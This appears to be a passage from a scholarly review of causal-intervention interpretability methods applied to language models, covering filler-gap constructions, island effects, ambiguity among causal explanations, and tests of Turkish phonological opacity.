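A benchmark that trains a separate map for each task cannot show whether two tasks share a mechanism. *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions* (Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald, 2025) tests for shared mechanisms by training a map on one construction and using it on another. The paper's seven constructions look quite different on the surface. The expected next word or punctuation mark is in bold.

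| Construction | With a filler | Without a filler |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded question after *know* | I know who the man liked **.** | I know that the man liked **him** |
| Embedded question after *wonder* | I wonder who the man liked **.** | I wonder if the man liked **him** |
| Main-clause question | Who did the man like **?** | Did the man like **him** |
| Relative clause | The boy who the man liked **was** | The boy and the man liked **him** |
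| Cleft | It was the boy that the man liked **.** | It was clear that the man liked **the boy** |
| Pseudo-cleft | Who the man liked **was** | That the man liked **it** |
| Topicalization | Actually, the boy the man liked **.** | Actually, the man liked **the boy** |

In the causal rule, *f* is 1 if the sentence has a filler and 0 if it does not. When *f* is 1, *g* gives a continuation that leaves the object position empty. When *f* is 0, *g* gives an object.

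DAS learned one direction for each layer and each position from the filler to the verb. The training data came either from a single construction or from all constructions except one. The experimenters then tested the fixed direction on other constructions. For instance, a direction learned from embedded questions might make the model continue "It was clear that the man liked" as if it contained a gap. The patterns were similar in Pythia models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters.

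Two controls without filler–gap dependencies showed much less transfer. The first was subject–verb agreement, which covers a similar distance. In the second, an intransitive verb leads to a full stop ("Yesterday some man ran.") and a transitive one leads to *him*. Many filler–gap pairs have these same outputs, so a direction that merely favoured full stops over pronouns should have worked on this control too. In single-clause sentences, every filler–gap comparison showed significantly more transfer than both controls at every position.

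Boguraev and colleagues also varied whether the missing object was animate, as in *who* and *him*, or inanimate, as in *what* and *it*. Combining the coefficients of their regression for the 1.4-billion-parameter model gives these typical odds scores at the best layer:

| Position | Construction in training, same animacy | New construction, same animacy | Construction in training, other animacy | New construction, other animacy |
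|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filler | 4.04 | 1.98 | 1.16 | 0.54 |
| *the* | 3.97 | 2.45 | 2.55 | 1.83 |
| Noun | 2.99 | 1.95 | 1.59 | 0.95 |
| Verb | 11.55 | 10.83 | 7.09 | 6.77 |

Moving to a new construction halves the score at the filler but lowers it by only about 6% at the verb, a drop that was not statistically significant. However, the verb comes directly before the output, so the state there may already contain the expectation that no object follows, regardless of what produced that expectation. Transfer at the earlier positions is weaker, but it is better evidence that the constructions share a representation of the filler.

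Animacy has a surprisingly large effect. At the filler, a direction works better on a new construction with the same animacy than on its own construction with the other animacy. The usual grammars of English gap constructions give no reason to distinguish animate from inanimate fillers. Boguraev and colleagues compare the effect to the lexical boost in psychology, where people reuse a sentence structure more readily if some of the words are the same. But changing the animacy also changes the output from *him* to *it*, so part of the effect may come from the specific words that the direction was trained to make more or less likely.

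### How much grammar a transfer test assumes

Linguists describe what these constructions share in different ways. In Chomsky's 1977 account, the filler moves out of the gap position. In Gazdar's 1982 account, nothing moves, and the information that a phrase is missing passes through the sentence's structure. Someone who prefers stored patterns could say that the constructions resemble each other. Supporters of all three views could accept the pairs in the table above, because each pair shows only whether there is a filler and what can come next.

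The transfer test is nearly neutral between linguistic theories. A positive result means that a direction learned from one construction also controls another, and the experimenter does not have to decide whether that direction represents movement, a missing phrase or a learned resemblance. But a test for an unpronounced word in the gap position would make sense only in theories of grammar that include such words.

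The experimenter still makes some grammatical assumptions when choosing constructions and aligning them. For example, the template puts *who* in a question and *the boy* in a cleft in the same column, so a failure to transfer might mean that the network has no common mechanism, or that it keeps the information in a different place. Explaining the strength of transfer requires further grammatical assumptions.

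Boguraev and colleagues built a network of the constructions, linking one to another if a direction transferred well from the first to the second. They compared the links with how often each construction occurs in 16,622 sentences of web text. Relative clauses occurred 504 times, embedded questions 308 times, main-clause questions 82 times, clefts 20 times, and pseudo-clefts and topicalizations 6 times each. Rare constructions tended to receive more transfer, and frequent ones tended, more weakly, to provide it. They suggest that a model's training data contains too few pseudo-clefts for it to develop a separate mechanism for them, so it uses one that it learned from similar, more common sentences.

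Topicalization and relative clauses don't fit this pattern. Topicalization is rare but receives little transfer, and relative clauses are the most frequent but provide little. Boguraev and colleagues explain both exceptions by grammatical similarity. In their regression, the odds score at *the* is about 2.1 higher when two constructions have the same type of filler, and the score at the verb is about 4.1 higher when the same kind of phrase contains them. Topicalization has an unusual filler, and relative clauses are the only constructions in the set contained in a noun phrase.

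This explanation is plausible, but it was proposed after the exceptions were found, and a handful of constructions cannot test it independently. It also depends on the choice of grammar. The researchers classify the filler of a cleft as an unpronounced null element, although the visible phrase in that slot is *the boy*. If they had classified clefts by their visible phrase, clefts and topicalizations would have had the same type of filler. Any linguist can accept that topicalization receives little transfer in this network, but attributing this to a different type of filler assumes one way of describing English.

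Transfer also depends on the surrounding sentence. In "I know who the nurse said that the man liked", the gap is one clause further away. Directions from single-clause sentences worked as far as *nurse*, lost much of their effect at *said*, and then slowly recovered, with clear transfer at *liked*. Boguraev and colleagues summarise this as weak transfer across clause boundaries. The early success is unsurprising because a left-to-right model can't distinguish the two kinds of sentence before *said*. The recovery at *liked* suggests that the model returns to the single-clause mechanism when an object could follow, though this may again be a late expectation about the next word. It is still unclear whether the model uses a different mechanism in the middle of the sentence or the same one in different coordinates.

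Desai and Nair (2026), in *Filling in the Mechanisms*, studied how much text a network needs before the constructions share a representation. They applied the transfer test to questions and topicalization in a small model trained on up to 100 million words, roughly what an English-speaking child hears by age 12. They report that a shared representation may develop, but that it varies between words and constructions and requires far more input than children need. Some evidence suggests that children are sensitive to filler–gap dependencies at 18 months. The transfer can be measured without a linguistic theory, but Desai and Nair's conclusion that children need language-specific biases also assumes that no other general-purpose learner could manage with less data.

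### Shared components without a learned direction

Kumon and Yanaka looked for shared mechanisms without fitting a map. They used activation patching, which replaces the entire output of an attention head or perceptron with its output for the source sentence. They tested the same seven kinds of filler–gap sentence, eight contexts for negative polarity items, and a control task in which the model has to name the country of a capital city.

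In Pythia-1B, the same three attention heads, two in layer 7 and one in layer 9, helped determine the output in all the filler–gap constructions. The larger Pythia models and two Gemma 3 models also had shared mechanisms for these constructions. Negative polarity items showed no common pattern. With *no*, for example, information reached the last word in earlier layers than in other contexts. Kumon and Yanaka suggest that negative polarity items depend on meaning as well as structure, in ways that differ between contexts.

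Shared attention heads are weaker evidence than a shared feature, because one head can carry several kinds of information. Amplifying the output of the three heads made Pythia-1B better at preferring grammatical filler–gap sentences over ungrammatical ones, but it also improved subject–verb agreement across distracting nouns. The heads may therefore also help with other long-distance relations.

The same study is a reason to distrust the exact transfer scores from DAS. Kumon and Yanaka trained directions on six constructions and tested them on the seventh, once with words from the training vocabulary and once with entirely new words and a new template. The directions failed to generalise to the new sentences, while the results of activation patching hardly changed. Boguraev and colleagues tested on new sentences that shared many words and outputs with the training set. Their scores may be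 partly due to this overlap, as the animacy effect also suggests.

The filler–gap directions might also be parasite features. Sutter and colleagues did not re-examine the filler–gap experiments, and the controls that Boguraev and colleagues used don't rule this out. Those controls test whether a filler–gap direction works on an unrelated task, but not whether the same training could have produced a direction for an absurd rule, such as one in which animate subjects leave a gap and inanimate subjects don't. A parasite could even transfer between constructions if they shared both a direction that separates the two kinds of sentence and another that suppresses objects.

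The outputs vary (a full stop, a question mark or *was*), which makes a simple parasite less likely. Patching, which uses no learned map, also supports a shared mechanism. The conclusion that filler–gap constructions share some of their processing is therefore fairly secure. It is less certain that the learned directions are the model's own representation of the filler, or that their odds scores measure how much the constructions share. Plotting the outputs around these directions and fitting an absurd rule in the same locations would help test these claims.

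### Extraction from joined verb phrases

Some sentences have a filler and a possible gap but still sound wrong. English speakers generally accept "I know what she looked down and saw", but "I know what she hates art and loves" is odd. In both, *what* is the object of the second verb only. John Ross proposed in 1967 that a phrase cannot move out of just one member of a pair joined by *and*. Linguists use the term "islands" for structures that block a filler in this way. Ross's constraint correctly rules out the odd sentence, but it also rules out the acceptable one.

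Boguraev and Mahowald (2026), in *Causal Drawbridges*, started from an earlier study in which 442 people had rated 46 such verb phrases on a seven-point scale. The ratings form a gradient, with many phrases between clearly good and clearly bad. For the 33 phrases that suited their method, Boguraev and Mahowald measured how strongly a language model connects *what* with a gap:

score = [*S*(object | *what*) − *S*(object | *that*)] − [*S*(gap | *what*) − *S*(gap | *that*)]

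Here *S* is surprisal, the negative logarithm of a continuation's probability. Suppose replacing *that* with *what* raises the surprisal of *it* from 3 to 9 and lowers the surprisal of a full stop from 7 to 2. The score is then 6 − (−5) = 11. In an island, the same replacement might raise the first surprisal by only 1 and lower the second by only 1, for a score of 2.

The correlation between this score and the human ratings ranged from 0.54 to 0.80 across 25 models with 70 million to 9 billion parameters. This finding does not depend on a theory of islands. It also involves no intervention, so parasite features cannot affect it.

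To find out how the models do this, Boguraev and Mahowald trained DAS on ordinary questions such as "I saw what she got" and tested the resulting direction on sentences such as "I saw what she went back and got". They used GPT-2, Pythia-410M and Qwen2-0.5B. The higher the probability a model assigned to a gap after a verb phrase, the better the direction learned from ordinary questions worked there. They interpret this to mean that the models use the same filler–gap mechanism for all these sentences, but that it is blocked to varying degrees.

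The evidence for a common mechanism is similar to that from the seven constructions and has the same weaknesses. Saying that the mechanism is "blocked" is a stronger claim, because the correlation would look the same if the mechanism just responded less to combinations of verbs unlike those it had learned from, with no separate process blocking it. Choosing between these descriptions requires a theory of what islands are, or a way to find the blocking process itself.

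Boguraev and Mahowald looked for that process by training DAS on eight clearly acceptable and eight clearly unacceptable verb phrases, holding out two of each kind in every run. The base was always unacceptable, such as "I saw what she baked cookies and won", and the source was acceptable, such as "I saw what she looked down and saw". A successful swap made the model predict a full stop after the base. The positions of all 33 verb phrases along the learned directions, including the intermediate phrases not used to train DAS, also correlated with the models' scores. The "drawbridge" in the title is this feature, which lets the filler through to varying degrees.

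They expected the effect mainly at the second verb, but it began at the first. The pairs are far from minimal, since they differ in both verbs and everything between them. A simple classifier given only standard word vectors for the first verb phrase sorted all 16 phrases correctly. DAS could therefore have detected a difference in vocabulary and linked it to a direction that makes a gap more likely. The gradient does not rule this out, because vocabulary may change with acceptability.

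As a safeguard, they trained a second direction with the labels reversed and subtracted its odds score from the first direction's. A large difference is evidence against the simplest kind of parasite, which should fit either set of labels. But the reversed task may not be comparable, because its target after an unacceptable phrase is a continuation the model already tends to prefer. Every swap in this experiment also goes from acceptable to unacceptable sentences, so the results don't show whether the reverse swap would have the opposite effect. Of the findings on sentence structure, this one is the most vulnerable to the parasite problem.

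Boguraev and Mahowald also placed 100,000 short passages from Project Gutenberg books along one direction learned at the word *and* in GPT-2. Near the acceptable end were passages such as "crept up and stolen" and "look up and see", along with uses of *to* that express a purpose. Near the other end were "meat and bread", "books and papers", and words such as *or* and *nor*. They propose that *and* has a slightly different meaning in the acceptable sentences, where it relates two parts of one event, than in the others, where it only adds one thing to another.

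Linguists had already suggested similar distinctions. Ross thought that "went to the store and bought" came from "went to the store to buy", so its *and* was not a true conjunction. Andrew Kehler argued in 2002 that extraction is possible if the second event follows from the first or comes naturally after it, but not if the two are merely parallel. Unlike Ross, Boguraev and Mahowald treat the distinction as a matter of degree and as part of the meaning of *and*.

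A simpler explanation of the passages is that the direction might record only whether a noun comes directly before *and*, as it does in *hates art and*, *baked cookies and* and *meat and*, but not in *looked down and* or *crept up and*. Boguraev and Mahowald acknowledge that they can't rule out surface properties such as whether the first verb takes an object. Ross's own example, "what she went to the store and bought", would be a useful test because it has a noun before *and* but allows extraction. If the proposal is right, its *and* should fall near the acceptable end.

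## When several causal models fit the same network

Like the direction at *and*, any feature that passes the intervention test may fit more than one hypothesis. Better test inputs can help researchers choose between hypotheses already proposed, but untested ones may fit the same results. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) counted how many hypotheses fit, using networks small enough to search exhaustively.

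### Counting the explanations of a small network

One of their networks computes "exclusive or", which is true if exactly one of its two inputs, *p* and *q*, is true. The network has two hidden layers with three neurons each. One algorithm for this function works out "*p* or *q*" and "*p* and *q*", then checks that only the first is true. Another works out "*p* but not *q*" and "*q* but not *p*", then checks whether either is true. The two algorithms always give the same answer, but their intermediate variables differ. Méloux and colleagues listed 56 such formulas for a network of this depth.

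Researchers searched a network for groups of neurons that could hold the variables of two formulas, and scored each assignment by interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). They found 159 assignments with a perfect score, including some for each formula. A perfect score therefore did not establish which algorithm the network used or where its variables were.

Starting from the network rather than an algorithm produced even more explanations. The researchers found 85 circuits, parts of the network that compute the function correctly with everything else removed. They labelled each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate. Several labels often fit the same neuron. For example, a neuron whose value is *p* + *q* can be 0, 1 or 2. A cut-off between 0 and 1 makes it an "or" gate, and one between 1 and 2 makes it an "and" gate. The labels had to be consistent from layer to layer, but the average circuit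 still had about 536 interpretations.

Larger networks had more explanations. Increasing each hidden layer from two neurons to five raised the median number of perfect assignments from 8 to 3,700, and the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect assignment, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation.

The exact counts are a poor guide to language models. Two binary inputs can be combined in only four ways, ignoring some random noise, which gives 16 ordered pairs of base and source and few chances to detect a wrong hypothesis. A test with 200 Turkish stems has 40,000 pairs. Training a network on up to four functions at once also reduced the number of explanations. But the search covered only groups of neurons, and allowing rotations would have added candidates. A larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros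 from ones had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at larger scales has to show why it would.

How much this weakens a claim to have found "the" feature depends on whether the ambiguity is about the feature's location or its identity. If swapping backness works in both layer 6 and layer 9, that matters little to a linguist who only wants to know whether the network uses backness. But if a different feature passes the test on the same pairs, the linguist doesn't know which feature the network uses. A defensible claim would be that something at this location plays the causal role of backness, and that certain named alternatives failed the same test.

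Some researchers may not need a unique explanation. Méloux and colleagues point out that physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which posit different entities but predict the same results. Someone who wants only to predict or control a network can likewise accept more than one explanation. But *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) notes that a realist, who wants the algorithm the network actually implements, needs evidence that singles it out. Choosing the simplest explanation does not always help. The same paper describes a case in which a symmetry of the network swaps the two simplest explanations, so any preference that respects the symmetry must rank them equally.

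### What a score of 75% can mean

Partial success creates a different ambiguity. Suppose an experimenter tests two networks on the Turkish plural, using four front stems as bases and the same 100 back stems as sources for each base. Every swap should change *-ler* to *-lar*. The table gives the number of successful swaps out of 100.

| Base | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| *ev* (house) | 100 | 75 |
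| *ip* (rope) | 100 | 75 |
| *el* (hand) | 100 | 75 |
| *yüz* (face) | 0 | 75 |
| IIA | 75% | 75% |

In network A, the causal rule holds perfectly for three quarters of the words. The network may have stored *yüzler* as a unit. In network B, the rule applies to every word but is unreliable, meaning that its failures follow no pattern the experimenter has found. The same pair still always gives the same result in a network of this kind. If the same 25 sources failed with every base, network B would also follow an exact rule for some of the words, and the exceptions would be among the sources.

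The share of successful swaps can differ from the share of words that follow the rule. Suppose a swap works only when the base and source words both follow the rule. If 75% of words follow it, only 0.75 × 0.75 ≈ 56% of pairs allow a successful swap. In that case, an IIA of 75% would mean that about 87% of words follow the rule.

In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) handle causal models that only partly fit a network by assigning different inputs to different models. They fine-tuned GPT-2 small to add three numbers from 1 to 10 without error, then tested causal models whose intermediate variable was one of the numbers, the sum of two of them, or the total. DAS could swap each number separately up to layer 4, but only the total by layer 11. In the layers between, the sum of the first two numbers did better than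 the other partial sums, probably because GPT-2 reads from left to right, but no partial sum scored perfectly.

The causal model that computes the total in one step scored perfectly in every layer. This doesn't show how the network adds, because the model has no intermediate steps to test. Pîslar and colleagues call it the trivial model and use it for inputs that no other model explains.

The method first runs the swaps for all pairs of inputs under each causal model. It then builds a group of inputs for each model, starting with those whose swaps succeed most often and stopping before the group's average success rate falls below a chosen threshold. It assigns the largest group to its model and repeats the procedure with the remaining inputs. In the resulting combined model, the network might add *x* and *y* first for some inputs and *y* and *z* first for others.

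A combined model has two scores. One is its faithfulness, measured by IIA. The other, which Pîslar and colleagues call strength, is its coverage:

coverage = 1 − (inputs assigned to the trivial model) / (all inputs)

Assigning every input to the trivial model gives perfect faithfulness but no coverage, whereas using one informative model for every input gives full coverage but usually less than perfect faithfulness. In layer 7 of the addition network, combinations of models covered more inputs than single models did when the required interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) was 0.9 or higher.

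The second task was to evaluate logical formulas such as "not (not X and Y)", with 64 possible inputs. In the comparisons that Pîslar and colleagues discuss for layer 10, single models covered at most half of the inputs with perfect faithfulness, while combinations covered 75% and 88%. When the required IIA was 0.8, both single and combined models covered all the inputs.

These figures overstate the evidence somewhat. The procedure groups inputs precisely when swaps between them succeed, so high accuracy within a group is partly a result of the selection. The evidence would be more convincing if the experimenter could describe the group, for example as native Turkish stems, and then confirm the rule on new members. For network A above, a combined model would assign *yüz* to the trivial model and explain the other three bases perfectly. The bases in network B cannot be divided this way, so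 the experimenter would have to report full coverage with an IIA of 75%.

### How Llama counts months

Two algorithms that agree on every ordinary answer may still predict different results for the right swap. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) looked for such a swap in Llama-3.1-8B, using questions like "what month is six months after August?" The model could move six places around a circle of twelve months, directly from August to February, or it could add 6 and 8 to get 14 and then convert 14 to February. The circular algorithm was a reasonable guess because the model's hidden states for the months form a circle, and small networks trained on this kind of arithmetic compute with circles.

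DAS alone didn't distinguish between the algorithms. Swapping the starting month at the last token worked almost perfectly just before the perceptron in layer 18. Just after it, the success rate was about 80 percentage points lower, and the answer could be swapped instead. The perceptron therefore seems to combine the month with the number of months to add, but both algorithms include such a step.

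The decisive experiment copied the part of the hidden state that encodes the answer from a month question into an ordinary addition problem. If Llama had computed "six months after August" on the circle, the state would contain February or perhaps 2, but not 14. In over 60% of cases, the model wrote the sum that the addition algorithm predicts, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high, such as 114. It never wrote a month. It also distinguished 9 from 21, although both correspond to September. In the other direction, copying from "6+8=" into a month question made the model answer "February". Such swaps succeeded at least 40% of the time for months, weekdays and hours.

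A parasite feature is an unlikely explanation because Feucht and colleagues fitted DAS separately on each task, so the maps could not have learned a connection between month questions and numbers like 14. The addition algorithm also explains some of the model's errors. For month questions that Llama got wrong, such as "twenty months after October", copying the state into an addition problem produced the correct sum, here 30, in 63% of cases, so the model had often added correctly and then failed to convert the sum to a month.

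The result covers only one model and only questions that ask for a later time. Llama might answer "what month is four months before July?" differently, and the researchers did not work out how it turns 14 into February. But the choice between the two algorithms is fairly secure, because it depends on an outcome that only one of them predicts.

### Comparing networks without naming an algorithm

Feucht and colleagues could name both candidates in advance. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* proposes a test for cases where this isn't possible. The test checks whether two networks work in the same way, without requiring a description of how they work. It is based on the principle that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that fits one also fits the other.

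The test, called Congruity, creates variants of each network by changing parts that don't matter for the task. A variant should share its original's interpretation. The test then measures how well a linear transformation can turn one network's hidden states into another's, and checks whether the original is closer to its own variant or to the other network. If the two networks work alike, each should win about half the time. With *n* rounds of two comparisons each, and *s* wins for the network's own variant, the score is

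congruity = 1 − |*s*/*n* − 1|

In ten rounds, 20 wins give a score of 0, 13 wins give 0.7, and 10 wins give 1.

To check the test against known answers, the researchers wrote six programs that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the programs sort the list, and two use counting to find duplicates. They made 100 networks from each program. Networks from the same program had high congruity. Average congruity was 0.43 between different sorting programs, but 0.01 between sorting and counting programs.

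They also compared language models on indirect object identification, a task in which the model must choose the correct one of two names. Congruity averaged 0.13 between GPT-2 and Pythia models, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families. This agrees with earlier circuit analyses, which found different mechanisms in GPT-2 and Pythia.

A linguist could use such a test to see whether the ten Finnish networks of Silfverberg and colleagues had learned consonant gradation in the same way. But a high score would not show what they had learned, because two networks that both use backness would match, and two that both memorised their plurals might match too. The score is evidence about a linguistic hypothesis only if one of the networks has a known mechanism, like those made from the six programs.

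A low score is also hard to interpret linguistically, because it may reflect a difference that is irrelevant to any theory of language, such as sorting in ascending rather than descending order. Whether two networks count as equivalent depends on the level of detail chosen for the interpretation. At the coarsest level, any two networks with the same outputs are equivalent, while at the finest, a network is equivalent only to an exact copy of itself. The similarity measure is also linear, so it may miss a correspondence between curved representations.

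### Who chooses the variables

These methods either start from variables that someone has defined or, like Congruity, leave the variables undefined. Some critics conclude that causal variables are subjective. Causal analysis can determine what happens when a variable changes only after someone has decided what counts as a variable and what counts as changing it. Epidemiologists face the same problem. Miguel Hernán argued in 2016 that "does obesity cause death?" has no definite answer until someone specifies how a person's weight changes and over what period. Diet, surgery and illness all reduce weight but affect survival differently.

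On this view, an experiment can rule out some hypotheses that use the chosen variables, but it provides no evidence about hypotheses that use others. The objection also applies to algorithms that find variables automatically, because they rely on assumptions about the form of a variable, and people judge those assumptions by whether the results look sensible. The critics say researchers should publish how they defined and labelled each variable, so that others can check samples and disagree. In a Turkish experiment, this would mean publishing the value assigned to every stem and explaining why *saat* (hour) counts as front.

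In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) count a network as implementing an algorithm if the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network after some permitted change of coordinates. Whether a network implements a given algorithm therefore depends on which changes are permitted. If every change is permitted, almost any network implements every algorithm that solves its task. They are willing to accept even this as a minimal sense of "implement", because the map between the algorithm and the network still lets an experimenter control the network, but they deny that every true claim that a network implements an algorithm is a good explanation.

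They argue that a good explanation should predict what happens in cases nobody has examined. Suppose a child can judge whether two shapes and two faces show the same relation (both pairs match, or both differ). If the child does this by comparing the results of two separate comparisons, the ability should extend to pairs of arrows. A network can pass the corresponding test only if it encodes new inputs in the same variables as the old ones, and an artificial map gives no reason to expect that it will. They cite work by Huang and colleagues in which variables found with linear maps helped predict how a model would handle unfamiliar versions of a task.

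This standard can favour a less exact model. Suppose a network writes correct plurals except for *köprü* (bridge), which it gives a back ending. A causal model that lists *köprü* as back fits the network perfectly. A model that uses the last vowel makes one wrong prediction, but it lets us say that the network has misrepresented *köprü*. Geiger and colleagues suggest that a simpler model may be more useful for predicting behaviour, even if another fits the known cases better. The same reasoning supports caution about combined models, because we can always make them more faithful by moving inputs that fit badly to another group.

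Testing generalisation answers the strongest version of the subjectivity argument, since a variable that merely seemed sensible to someone can fail on new words. Researchers still have some choice between variables. In ordinary spelling, a class of back vowels and a list of four letters give every Turkish stem the same value, even a new one, so someone who only wants to predict plurals can use either. A linguist who cares about the difference has to decide that it is worth testing, and needs inputs for which the two give different values, such as speech or an unfamiliar spelling.

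## Where rule-based, constraint-based and emergent accounts predict different results

The three linguistic accounts agree on regular Turkish plurals, but writing each one as a causal model shows that they place different variables between input and output.

In the rule-based model, the stem and suffix determine a stored underlying form, the first rule turns this into an intermediate form, and the last rule gives the output. In the constraint-based model, the underlying form leads to many candidates at once. Each candidate has a variable for its violations of each constraint. These violations determine its rank or score, and a comparison of all the candidates gives the output. In the emergent model, the input determines a similarity to every stored word, and the total similarity for each ending determines the output.

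| Variable | Rules | Constraints | Emergent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stem and output | yes | yes | yes |
| Underlying form | yes | yes | no |
| Intermediate form | yes | only in some versions | no |
| Violation that several repairs can avoid | no | yes | no |
| Similarity to individual stored words | no | no | yes |

Finding an underlying form in a network can't distinguish rule-based from constraint-based accounts, because either rules or constraints could turn that form into a surface form. In *Differentiable Generative Phonology*, Wu, Ponti and Cotterell (2021) define a phonology as a function from underlying forms to surface forms and leave open which of the two computes it. They built a neural version in which the underlying form is a vector, and it predicted missing word forms best when that vector did not depend on the letters the model had already produced. But they built the underlying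 form into the architecture, so their result doesn't show whether an ordinary network develops one.

### A vowel whose cause has disappeared

A sound pattern is opaque if its cause or effect is not visible in the surface form. The Turkish for "your baby" is opaque. The suffix for "your" is *-n* after a vowel, as in *araban* (your car), and has an extra vowel after a consonant, as in *temelin* (your foundation). In the analysis that Baković (2005), in *Opaque feeding interactions*, adopts, speakers store the suffix as *-n*, and a rule inserts a vowel to separate the two consonants. Another rule deletes *k* between vowels before a suffix. Becker, Ketrez and Nevins describe this deletion in *etek* (skirt), whose accusative is *etei*. (Turkish spelling has *ğ* where the *k* is missing. The forms here show the sounds.)

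For *bebek* (baby), the rules apply in this order:

*bebek+n* → *bebekin* → *bebein*

The inserted vowel separated *k* from *n*, but the *k* was then deleted, so nothing in *bebein* shows why the vowel was needed. Baković (2007), in *A revised typology of opaque generalisations*, calls this self-destructive feeding because one rule allows another to apply, and the second then removes the reason for the first. Linguists have often misclassified the case as counterbleeding, in which the later rule would have blocked the earlier one if it had applied first. Here, ordering deletion first would not block insertion. The *k* would not yet be between vowels, so it would stay, and insertion would give *bebekin*.

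Standard Optimality Theory compares all candidates in a single parallel step. The constraints below are in Baković's order from left to right, though the order of the first two does not affect which candidate wins.

| Candidate | No final cluster | No *k* between vowels | Keep consonants | Insert no vowels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *bebekn* | violated | | | |
| *bebekin* | | violated | | violated |
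| *beben* (wins) | | | violated | |
| *bebein* (correct) | | | violated | violated |

Deleting the *k* already removes the cluster, so the extra vowel is unnecessary. *Bebein* violates every constraint that *beben* violates and one more, so no ranking of these constraints can make it win.

Baković considers adding a constraint against deleting a consonant unless it stands between vowels in the output. This eliminates *beben*, so *bebein* wins, but he finds the constraint questionable. Another repair leaves the *k* in the structure of the word but makes it silent.

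Stratal Optimality Theory restores the intermediate form by running the input through two or three grammars in a row, each with its own ranking. Nazarov and Pater (2017), in *Learning opacity in Stratal Maximum Entropy Grammar*, built a learner for a version that uses weights instead of rankings. In one of their cases, the Canadian pronunciation of *mitre*, the correct form has all the violations of a wrong competitor plus one more. No set of weights in a single grammar can make the correct form the most probable, but two grammars in a row can.

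For Turkish, the first grammar would have to rank "keep consonants" above "no *k* between vowels", which gives *bebekin*. The second would reverse this ranking and give *bebein*. Baković accepts such analyses only if there is independent evidence for the levels, which could be hard to find here because insertion and deletion happen at the same boundary in the same word.

Serial versions change one thing at a time. That alone does not produce *bebein*, because under the ranking in the table the best first change to *bebekn* is to delete the *k*, which gives *beben* again. McCarthy's *Hidden Generalizations* applies a theory in which the candidates are whole chains of forms. The chain *bebekn*, *bebekin*, *bebein* can win if deleting a consonant without first inserting a vowel counts as a worse violation than inserting the vowel. Because the grammar compares finished chains, a network that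 follows this theory need not compute the intermediate form *bebekin* before it chooses *bebein*.

We can derive what should happen if an experimenter prevents the insertion or the deletion. In the parallel grammars, preventing the insertion means excluding every candidate that has the inserted vowel, and preventing the deletion means excluding every candidate that lacks the *k*.

| Intervention on "your baby" | Ordered rules | Parallel constraints | Parallel, with the special constraint | Two grammars in a row |
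|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | *bebein* | *beben* (wrong) | *bebein* | *bebein* |
| no inserted vowel | *bebekn* | *beben* | *bebekn* | *bebekn* or *beben* |
| *k* stays | *bebekin* | *bebekin* | *bebekin* | *bebekin* |

The middle row is the useful one. Under ordered rules, cancelling the insertion restores the *k*, because the *k* is then never between vowels. With two grammars, the second repairs *bebekn* by deleting the *k* if it still ranks the cluster constraint highly. The parallel grammar with the special constraint matches the ordered rules in every row if that constraint ranks highest. So a network that returns *bebekn* makes the *k* depend on the vowel, but this alone does not prove that it applies ordered rules.

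This limits what Salhan and Voudouris can learn by looking for rule orderings with such interventions, as they propose. Their example of opacity, *kitapta* ("in the book"), doesn't test for an ordering either, because the stem's back vowel and voiceless *p*, which cause the two changes to the suffix, both appear in the surface form.

An emergent account could explain *bebein* by analogy with words such as *etek*, through a single pattern that replaces final *k* with *in*. The network should then have no variable that controls only the loss of *k* or only the new vowel. If the experimenter can produce *bebekin* as easily as the last row predicts, that counts against such a pattern.

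The experimenter could prevent the insertion by using *araban* as the source, since its suffix needs no extra vowel. The prompt has to make clear that the noun means "your baby", because *bebein* can also mean "of the baby". Invented stems in *-ek* would show whether the network has learned the pattern or only stored the words. This matters more for opaque patterns, since they were generally harder for Nazarov and Pater's learner to learn than transparent ones.

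It is uncertain whether speakers insert the vowel. *Do we need self-destructive feeding?* summarises a debate over whether the suffix is instead stored with its vowel, which then disappears after another vowel. If it is, *bebein* is no longer an example of self-destructive feeding, but it is still opaque, because deleting the *k* puts the suffix vowel directly after another vowel, where it should disappear. A rule-based grammar would have to delete suffix vowels before it deletes *k*, and forcing the suffix vowel out would again give *bebekn*. The prediction in the middle row is therefore the same either way.

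*Bebekn* ends in a cluster that Turkish does not allow, so a network might fail to write it for that reason alone. The same paper gives a second opaque case that avoids this problem. The suffix for "his" is *-sı* after a vowel and *-ı* after a consonant, and "his foot" is *ayaı*, from *ayak*. In the rule-based analysis, the *s* disappears after the *k*, and the *k* then disappears between vowels. Keeping the *s* should therefore keep the *k* too and give *ayaksı*. Turkish allows *ks* inside words such as *iksir* (potion), so a network should have less trouble producing *ayaksı* than *bebekn*.

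### One constraint behind several repairs

Linguists call it a conspiracy when several processes avoid the same configuration. Turkish inserts a vowel in *ipin* (your rope) and drops an *s* in *çanı* (his bell), and both changes prevent two consonants from meeting at the suffix. On a constraint-based account, a single constraint against clusters can cause both changes. A rule-based account states them as separate ordered rules, and nothing in the theory explains why they have the same effect. Baković considers conspiracies a notorious problem for rules but not for constraints.

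If the network has one variable for "the suffix would create a cluster", a map fitted on one repair should also work on the other. To test this, the experimenter could fit the map on words meaning "your ..." and apply it unchanged to words meaning "his ...", as researchers have done with different filler–gap constructions.

| Normal form | Inserted value | One shared constraint | Two separate rules |
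|---|---|---|---|
| *ipin* (your rope), used for fitting | no cluster | *ipn* | *ipn* |
| *çanı* (his bell), new | no cluster | *çansı* | *çanı* |
| *şişesi* (his bottle), new | cluster | *şişei* | *şişesi* |

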